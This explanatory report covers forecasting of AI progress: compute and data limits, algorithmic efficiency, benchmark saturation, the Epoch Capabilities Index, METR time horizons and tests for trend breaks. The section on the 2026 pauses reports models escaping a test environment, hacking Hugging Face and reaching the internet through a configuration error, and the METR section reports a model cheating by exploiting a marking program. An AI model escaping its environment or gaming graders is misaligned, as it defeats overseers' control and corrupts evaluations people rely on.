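Buildings and chips have kept up so far. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation the site could carry out about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times the total used to train Grok 4. The hardware for a training run on the old trend therefore exists, though it may not have been used for one. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August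 2024. Meta's Hyperion, due to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, would be three or four months behind that pace.

Several physical limits could still slow construction. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the shortage in 2025 was in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging rather than in the processors themselves. The memory feeds data to the processors, and the packaging joins the two into one unit. Electricity may be the next constraint. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each, whereas OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

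Larger sites also tend to take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* contrasts the first Colossus, which took 122 days, with Hyperion, which was then expected in late 2029 or 2030. Hyperion is now expected about two years earlier than that, and Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Long lead times are still a good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but Hyperion is now a weaker example of them.

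### Text and training environments

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. Longterm Wiki gives 2026 to 2032 as the period when that stock is projected to run out.

The range is wide partly because developers can choose how fast they use up the text. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 6 × (15 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^12), or 2.7 × 10^28 operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it reaches that amount around the start of 2028. A developer who prefers a smaller model that is cheaper to run might use 100 tokens per parameter and run out of text at 5.4 × 10^27 operations, around the end of 2026. Training on the text four times at 20 tokens per parameter, which lowers quality only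 a little, postpones the limit to the second half of 2029. All these dates move later if much of the compute goes to reinforcement learning instead of training on text.

Developers can also have one model write training text for another. Paraphrasing existing text seems to work, at least for the very small models tested in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. Synthetic text also makes compute harder to measure, because it isn't obvious whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards the total for a small model trained on its text.

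Reinforcement learning requires training environments, which are tasks with a way to check the result, such as a programming problem with automatic tests. Epoch AI says the time it takes to build them is one limit on how fast this training can grow. There is no public count of environments comparable to the 300 trillion token estimate for text, and a thousand near-copies of one task would improve a model less than a hundred different tasks would.

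A shortage of data would show up as a loss higher than the scaling law predicts for fresh text. Developers of closed models rarely publish the figures needed to check this. Outsiders would more likely notice test scores improving more slowly while compute kept growing, but that could also have other causes.

### Why estimates of efficiency differ twentyfold

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Published estimates of this reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

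The low figure covers pre-training only. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.8 times a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly growth of between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

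Aaron Scher got the high figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how fast the least compute any model had needed to reach a given test score fell between 2023 and 2025. His estimates, which he described as rough, ranged from about 16 to 60 times a year. They include gains from reasoning methods, which are absent from the older data, and two advantages that developers have when catching up. They can train a small model on a larger model's answers, in which case the larger model's compute isn't counted, and they can aim the training at well-known tests. The first developer to reach a new level has neither advantage, so the figure of 60 is unsuitable for predicting progress at the frontier.

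Even the threefold figure may depend on compute growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small models. These could account for less than a tenfold efficiency gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain over the period. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. The transformer improved the exponent in the scaling equation as well as the constant. A developer who stopped adding compute would therefore miss part of the efficiency gain.

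This makes a break harder to recognise in efficiency than in the other inputs. Compute and algorithms improved together for a decade, so a statistical fit can't easily separate their effects. The tenfold saving from reasoning methods could be a one-time jump, which would look like a high yearly rate in measurements that span it. The best sign of a lasting change would be capabilities rising faster for several years without faster growth in compute. METR has reported about a year of this at Anthropic.

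### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine compute and efficiency into a single measure called effective compute, which is the compute needed to get the same result with the methods of a fixed earlier date. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

Suppose compute growth slows to twofold a year in 2030, which would happen if budgets still grew by 34% a year and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. With efficiency still growing threefold a year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year. After five years it would have risen about 7,800-fold, an increase the old trend would have produced in 3.3 years.

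If better algorithms depend on experiments that need compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, slower compute growth would also slow efficiency growth. If the two growth rates kept their old proportion on a logarithmic scale, efficiency growth would fall from 3 to about 1.6 times a year. The last column of the table compares the new pace with the old, also on a logarithmic scale.

| Growth in efficiency | Effective compute before 2030, per year | After 2030, per year | New pace |
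|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times, unaffected by the slowdown | 15 times | 6 times | 66% |
| 3 times, slowing along with compute | 15 times | 3.2 times | 43% |
| 60 times, unaffected by the slowdown | 300 times | 120 times | 84% |

Under the more plausible assumptions in the first two rows, a severe compute slowdown cuts the rate of progress by between a third and more than half. A forecaster who wrongly applied the catch-up rate to the frontier would conclude that the slowdown hardly mattered.

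### Can scaling run until 2030?

Epoch AI has argued since 2024 that training compute can keep growing through 2030. Its report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined limits from power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall" (the minimum time a training step takes, however many chips share the work). It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations will probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and fourfold yearly growth would reach it in late 2029. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also finds continued growth feasible. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most likely reasons growth would depart from the trend. Investor sentiment matters because growth can continue only while investors expect a return.

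The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, more because of cost than physical limits. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he examined charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy on a mathematics contest rose with the logarithm of compute, but only about half as steeply for reinforcement learning as for letting the model think longer. The same gain therefore takes twice as many orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning, so matching a 100-fold increase in thinking time takes about 10,000 times as much.

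Scaling up reinforcement learning was affordable while it was a tiny part of the training budget. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites, it catches up with pre-training in eight months. From then on, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the cost of the whole training run by more than five. Having the model think longer doesn't avoid the expense, because the developer pays for the extra compute with every answer.

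Ord's slope comes from one model on one contest, and a better training recipe could change it. His point about the budget doesn't depend on the slope, and Epoch AI largely agrees with it. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the fast growth of reinforcement learning could not last much more than a year. Unlike Ord, it expects developers to return to larger training runs overall, which would help only if pre-training still improves models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* offers some evidence that it does. The paper fitted a relation between compute and test scores to eight Llama 3 models, and found that GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's compute, did at least as well as the relation predicts. If pre-training does still work, GPT-4.5 disappointed people because reasoning models offered the same gains at lower cost.

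Thinking time is also getting cheaper, which weakens Ord's other point. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But demand seems to have grown even faster, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

*Slowdown After 2028* makes a longer-range pessimistic case, predicting that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, at about the time natural text runs out. Growth would fall from Epoch AI's figure of fivefold a year to 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, roughly what better chips alone would provide on a flat budget. Repeating the six years of scaling that followed ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. The arguments on both sides are compatible with fast growth until about 2028, and the main disagreement is over whether AI will by then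 earn enough to pay for the next round of scaling.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also choose to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI said its new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic also halted some reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

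OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company has moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. This delay, Anthropic's latest, was still in force at the end of November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained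 model in its own research.

None of these pauses is long enough to bend a trend line by itself. At fivefold yearly growth, compute increases by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 1.6 points in that time, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Data-centre construction also continues during a pause, so a training run delayed from November to January can use more chips. Amodei has proposed the stronger step of blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds until safety measures catch up. If developers had to wait at every threshold, the rate of progress would fall.

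The halt on releases creates a separate problem for forecasters, because most public trend lines include only models that outsiders can test. If Anthropic keeps its best models to itself for several months, its public trend line will go flat while its internal progress continues, and the flat stretch will look just like a technical slowdown.

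## How benchmark results become a trend line

Compute can be charted in operations and text in tokens, but capability has no such unit. Researchers have to build one from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a way of marking the answers. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, while METR converts success on tasks into hours of human work. They do this because the score on any one benchmark soon stops being useful.

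### Why one benchmark makes a poor trend line

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

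Saturation also distorts a trend line long before the line ends. Even if models improve at a constant rate, their scores on a single test will hardly move while almost every problem is too hard, climb quickly once some come within reach, and flatten when only a few are left.

The two Tier 4 scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has only 43 problems. Readers can easily mistake such errors for a limit on what models can do. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and progress may appear to have stalled.

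SWE-bench Verified was for years a standard test of software repair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty checks lower them, so a change in the score is weak evidence of a change in ability.

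A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents a problem to the model, manages its notes and passes on its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player must work out, and humans can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no developer, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

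The foundation uses the lower score, 62.7%, for comparison with other models. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July, so the comparable gain is about 32 points. Plotting the higher score, 99.9%, would show a gain of about 70 points. The lower score belongs on the trend line, but the higher one better measures what the whole system can do on this test, since customers who have OpenAI's features get the better performance.

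A test's set-up can affect the slope of a trend line as well as its height. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, one of the four measures it examined, and suggests that this may be because models take that test without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without tools.

### One index from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) outlives its individual tests, because new ones can take over as old ones saturate. It relies on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to compare people who had sat different exams. The theory predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

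score = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes that point. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Take two models, A with an ability of 1 and B with an ability of 3, and two tests.

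| | Easier test (b = 0, a = 1) | Harder test (b = 3, a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 1) | 73% | 2% |
| Model B (θ = 3) | 95% | 50% |

The gap in ability is two units in both columns, but it produces a score difference of 22 percentage points on the easier test and 48 on the harder one. A third model, two units above B, would score 99% and 98%, leaving little room on either test to measure a stronger fourth model.

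Epoch AI starts with the scores and has to work backwards. Turning the formula round gives

θ = b + (1/a) × ln(score/(1 − score))

Suppose A had taken only the easier test and B only the harder one. A's 73% puts it one unit above the easier test's difficulty, and B's 50% puts it at the harder test's difficulty. To compare the two models, Epoch AI needs to know how far apart the tests are in difficulty, which it estimates from other models that have taken both. Its program fits all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together to best match all the scores, so new results can slightly change the scores of old models. OpenAI's o1, for instance, scored 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one.

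The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of a unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 150 is not "15% more capable" than one that scores 130. The table lists some of the models that set a record when they came out, with Epoch AI's 90% intervals.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
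| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none (reference point) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (reference point) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, while models that don't reason at length have gained 6.

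The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, or more than five months of progress at 14 points a year, while o1's is 2.8 points wide. Part of the widening comes from the scale's reference points, because uncertainty is zero at 150 by construction and grows with distance from it. The strongest models have probably also nearly solved more of the tests, which leaves fewer to measure them with. The 0.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 is far too small to tell which model is more capable.

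### From human working time to a horizon

METR's time horizon measures tasks in an easily understood unit, the time a skilled person takes to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length as the measure of difficulty because AI agents, models that carry out many actions in a row on a computer, seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step.

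Small errors add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If its developers halve the error rate to 0.5%, it has an even chance of finishing 138 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length, so steady improvement in reliability can produce exponential growth in task length. Real agents recover from some mistakes, and this is only a rough picture of why the trend might look as it does.

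To measure a horizon, METR first has people with suitable expertise attempt the tasks and records how long they take. The human time for a task is the average over the successful attempts, and where nobody succeeded METR falls back on an estimate. It then gives the same tasks to a model and notes which ones the model completes. To these results it fits a curve with the same S shape as the one in the ECI:

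P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

On this curve, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a steepness of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a sixteen-hour task. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Since σ(1.386) = 0.8, that length is four hours halved about 2.3 times (1.386/0.6), or about 48 minutes.

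The 80% horizon is calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) acknowledges that a curve with only two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. For example, if the next model did much better on long tasks, its 50% horizon could rise to five hours while the curve flattened to a steepness of 0.45. Its 80% horizon would then drop to about 35 minutes, even if it did no worse on any short task. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

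Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and calculates the doubling time from a straight line fitted to the points. But in the same analysis, four reasonable curves fitted METR's data about equally well and gave very different forecasts.

A model's 50% horizon is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. People often mistake it for how long the model can keep working, but the model may finish the tasks much sooner. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had given a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR later raised that estimate to 5 hours and 20 minutes using a revised set of tasks, TH1.1.

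### Where the horizon becomes unreliable

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the length of tasks that successive leading models could complete. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier.

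But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The upper end is 13 times the lower, which is nearly four doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. METR gave the next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, only a lower bound of 16 hours, and it considers estimates above that unreliable on the TH1.1 tasks.

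When so few failures remain, minor choices in the analysis can affect the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). This hardly affects the trend, because a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling. Even if the full cut applied to the newest models and none of it to those of early 2024, a doubling time of 89 days would lengthen to about 93.

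Cheating had a far larger effect. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. An agent cheats when, for example, it exploits the marking program instead of doing the task. The two figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is well over a year of progress, and METR called neither robust.

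Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to let difficulty vary freely with human time, instead of assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose with each doubling much as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps.

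Models seem to have progressed more slowly through the easy stretch than after it, so this does not appear to have created a false acceleration. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes in 21 months, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months, even though each doubling was harder. If Opus 4.6's horizon were only 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would still be under five months. If anything, Fithian's result makes the recent speed-up more impressive.

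### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from TH2, a new task set that includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the doubling time at 3.6 months. The table compares this with METR's earlier estimates.

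| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| TH1.1, since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6 times |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| TH2, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The TH1.1 figures date from January 2026, before the correction to the regularisation. The periods they cover overlap, so the 196-day figure includes the fast growth since 2024. Growth before then was therefore slower than that figure suggests.

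The growth estimate of 10 times a year is based on different tasks from METR's January estimate of 17 times, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a slowdown. With longer tasks added, the horizon still doubles about twice as fast as METR reported in its original paper, so the fast growth wasn't just a quirk of a nearly exhausted set of tasks.

METR also tested models on work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

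These results show that models are weaker at judgement than their horizons suggest, but not that their judgement is improving more slowly. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago it rated models "clearly below the bar". That is an improvement, although meeting the bar apparently doesn't require being useful to METR's own staff. Two such grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

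METR included its own robustness checks in the update. Nine days later, an outsider, ErnestScribbler (2026), published another on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. ErnestScribbler questioned the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known even though some rest on only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that no human completed. The reanalysis carried this uncertainty through to the final results.

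The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. When many people fail a task, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty, so completing it should count as completing a longer task.

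An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, and asked METR for the data. If it did, typical testers would have needed longer than the recorded times for the long tasks. METR would then have underestimated the newest models' horizons relative to those of older models, and true growth would be faster than it reports. If less capable people got the harder tasks, true growth would be slower than reported.

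### Could the acceleration come from the axis?

Neither scale has a natural unit of capability, and some critics doubt that either can show whether AI is speeding up. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks apart, and the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. That gain was larger in hours than all previous AI progress combined, but it was one and a quarter doublings. On the ECI, the gain was 5 points, from 150 to 155, which is fast but not exceptional.

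The two scales largely show the same trend in different units. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 4.3 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. A straight line on the ECI chart is therefore consistent with an exponential on METR's chart. However, the two trends aren't independent evidence, because both scales rely heavily on tasks that a program can grade, and a bias in such tasks would affect both.

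Switching from hours to doublings doesn't remove the problem, because the S-shaped curve is also a choice. With a discrimination of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same size as one from 73% to 88%. A somewhat different curve might fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. The ECI also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Designers also aim new benchmarks at the models available at the time. If the benchmarks of 2024 and 2025 suited reasoning models particularly well, the index could have bent upward for that reason alone.

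The critics are right about gradual curvature. Progress that is steady when measured in ECI points curves steeply upward when measured in hours, so whether AI is accelerating in this sense depends on which quantity one cares about.

A smooth change of axis, however, can't create a sudden change of pace. Epoch AI reports progress of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Suppose progress switches from the first rate to the second on some date. The table converts both rates with the five-point rule, for a model whose horizon on that date is ten minutes.

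| Unit | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Doublings of the horizon a year | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Minutes of horizon a year, at the moment of the break | 8.3 | 19.4 | 2.3 |

A smooth conversion to a new scale can change the slopes just before and just after a sharp break, but it keeps their ratio the same because it multiplies both by the same number. If y is the old scale and f(y) the new one, that number is f′(y), the derivative of the conversion at the level where the break occurs.

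The argument has two weak points. It applies only close to the break, where forecasters usually have few models and wide error bars. It also requires the conversion to be smooth at that level, and Fithian's flat stretch shows that a real scale may not be. On METR's scale, though, the irregularity weakens the critics' case, because horizons should grow more slowly as models leave the easy stretch at around 30 minutes, and they grew faster instead.

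Stretching or squeezing the scale can't change the order in which models reach a given level, though a different choice of benchmarks could. GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's series, came out in February 2025 with a score of 137.6. The small reasoning model o1-mini had scored 136.6 five months earlier, a difference well within the error, and o1 had already scored far above both.

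Forecasters can also avoid capability scales by measuring how much of a given kind of work AI completes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour internal research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. Readers can interpret these figures without choosing a capability scale, as long as the mix of tasks stayed about the same.

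## How to tell a break from noise

AI progress sped up in 2024 on both the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Researchers have analysed this acceleration with several methods and now have two more years of data to check it against, so it is the best example for learning how to recognise a break and how easy it is to be fooled.

### The bend of April 2024

Epoch AI first dated the acceleration using scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Out of 149 models, it kept the 17 that had set a new record on the ECI. It fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after, or 1.85 times as fast. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

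A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters. The analysis therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters and are better when lower. The bent line scored moderately better on both, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. These scores imply a typical error of about 2.8 points for the bent line and about 3.7 for the straight one.

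The size and date of the acceleration are much less certain than its existence. When Epoch AI resampled the data at random and repeated the fit, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

That interval ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, even though reasoning models are the usual explanation for the acceleration. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the two lines had to meet. If progress jumped in September and then continued at a steeper rate, lines that have to meet couldn't show the jump, so the steeper one would have to start early to reach the right height. Starting five months early raises it by about 3 points, (15.5 − 8.3) × 0.43, so a three-point jump in September would look like a bend in April.

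A misdated score may also have contributed. The data put Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, a record at the time. A later edition of Epoch AI's index separates two versions of the model, and gives the May version 127.2 points and the September version 132.7. The earlier data had therefore placed a September record in May, which helped raise the line at that point.

### Testing the curves on data they had not seen

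In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI dropped the requirement that the lines meet and judged each curve by how well it predicted later models. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts.

The eight candidate curves included a single straight line, quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, and a hyperbola. The study compared them by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models and recorded the errors, then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. Bending to match past noise doesn't help a curve in this test,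 because it makes the curve's predictions worse.

With so few models, one unusual score could decide the ranking. The study therefore left out each model in turn, or each tenth of the period for daily data, and ranked the curves again each time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns also counted as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

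Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted three of the measures best overall, while WeirdML showed no acceleration. But WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change of slope, so its result is weak evidence against a general acceleration.

Cross-validation can't correct for hindsight in the choice of candidate curves. By 2026, anyone choosing them already knew that reasoning models had arrived in late 2024 and done well. The split also doesn't identify the cause, because within the same few months developers began using more reinforcement learning, using more compute on each answer and training models to reason in text before answering.

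Epoch AI warns that the three measures that show an acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. The evidence for an acceleration in checkable tasks is strong, because it appears on three measures and remains when single models are removed. There is much less evidence about its exact size, and hardly any about other kinds of work.

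### Searching for the date inflates the evidence

The standard way to test for a break at a known date is the Chow test. It fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the date, and compares the errors:

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, and n is the number of models. The 2 is the number of parameters the second line adds, and the 4 is the total number in both lines. A large F means that splitting the data reduced the error by more than would normally happen by chance.

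The usual thresholds for F apply only if the researcher chose the date before looking at the data. A researcher who tries every date and reports the largest F needs a higher threshold, because trying many dates makes a large F more likely to arise by chance. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated such thresholds in 1993 and corrected some of them in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003). The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the methods to several breaks at unknown dates.

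The search can reverse the conclusion. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. It measured how much compute each of 17 leading models needed to match the best human expert, and how good each model's final result was. On both measures, the largest F occurred at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, with values of 26.5 for compute and 7.2 for the final result.

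If someone had named that date beforehand, an F of 7.2 would have had a p-value of about 0.008, meaning that a trend with no break would produce an F that large less than 1% of the time. Jaffe and Sherburn instead generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and searched each one for its best date. This gave a p-value of 0.12, about 15 times higher, so they reported no significant break in the final results. The break in compute remained significant, with a p-value below 0.001. Whether the same experiments show a significant break therefore depends on the measure, which is a good reason to choose the measure in advance as well as the date.

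Simulations can also show how often a method raises false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, tests a detector that searches for the best breakpoint and raises an alarm if the slope has at least doubled. With moderate noise, the detector caught a true doubling within two or three months. But it raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

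Suppose a doubling occurs in one period out of five and the detector always catches it. Then 100 periods would produce 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so about three alarms in five would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using their detector only to flag cases for further investigation. On the real data, the detector found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, just below its threshold.

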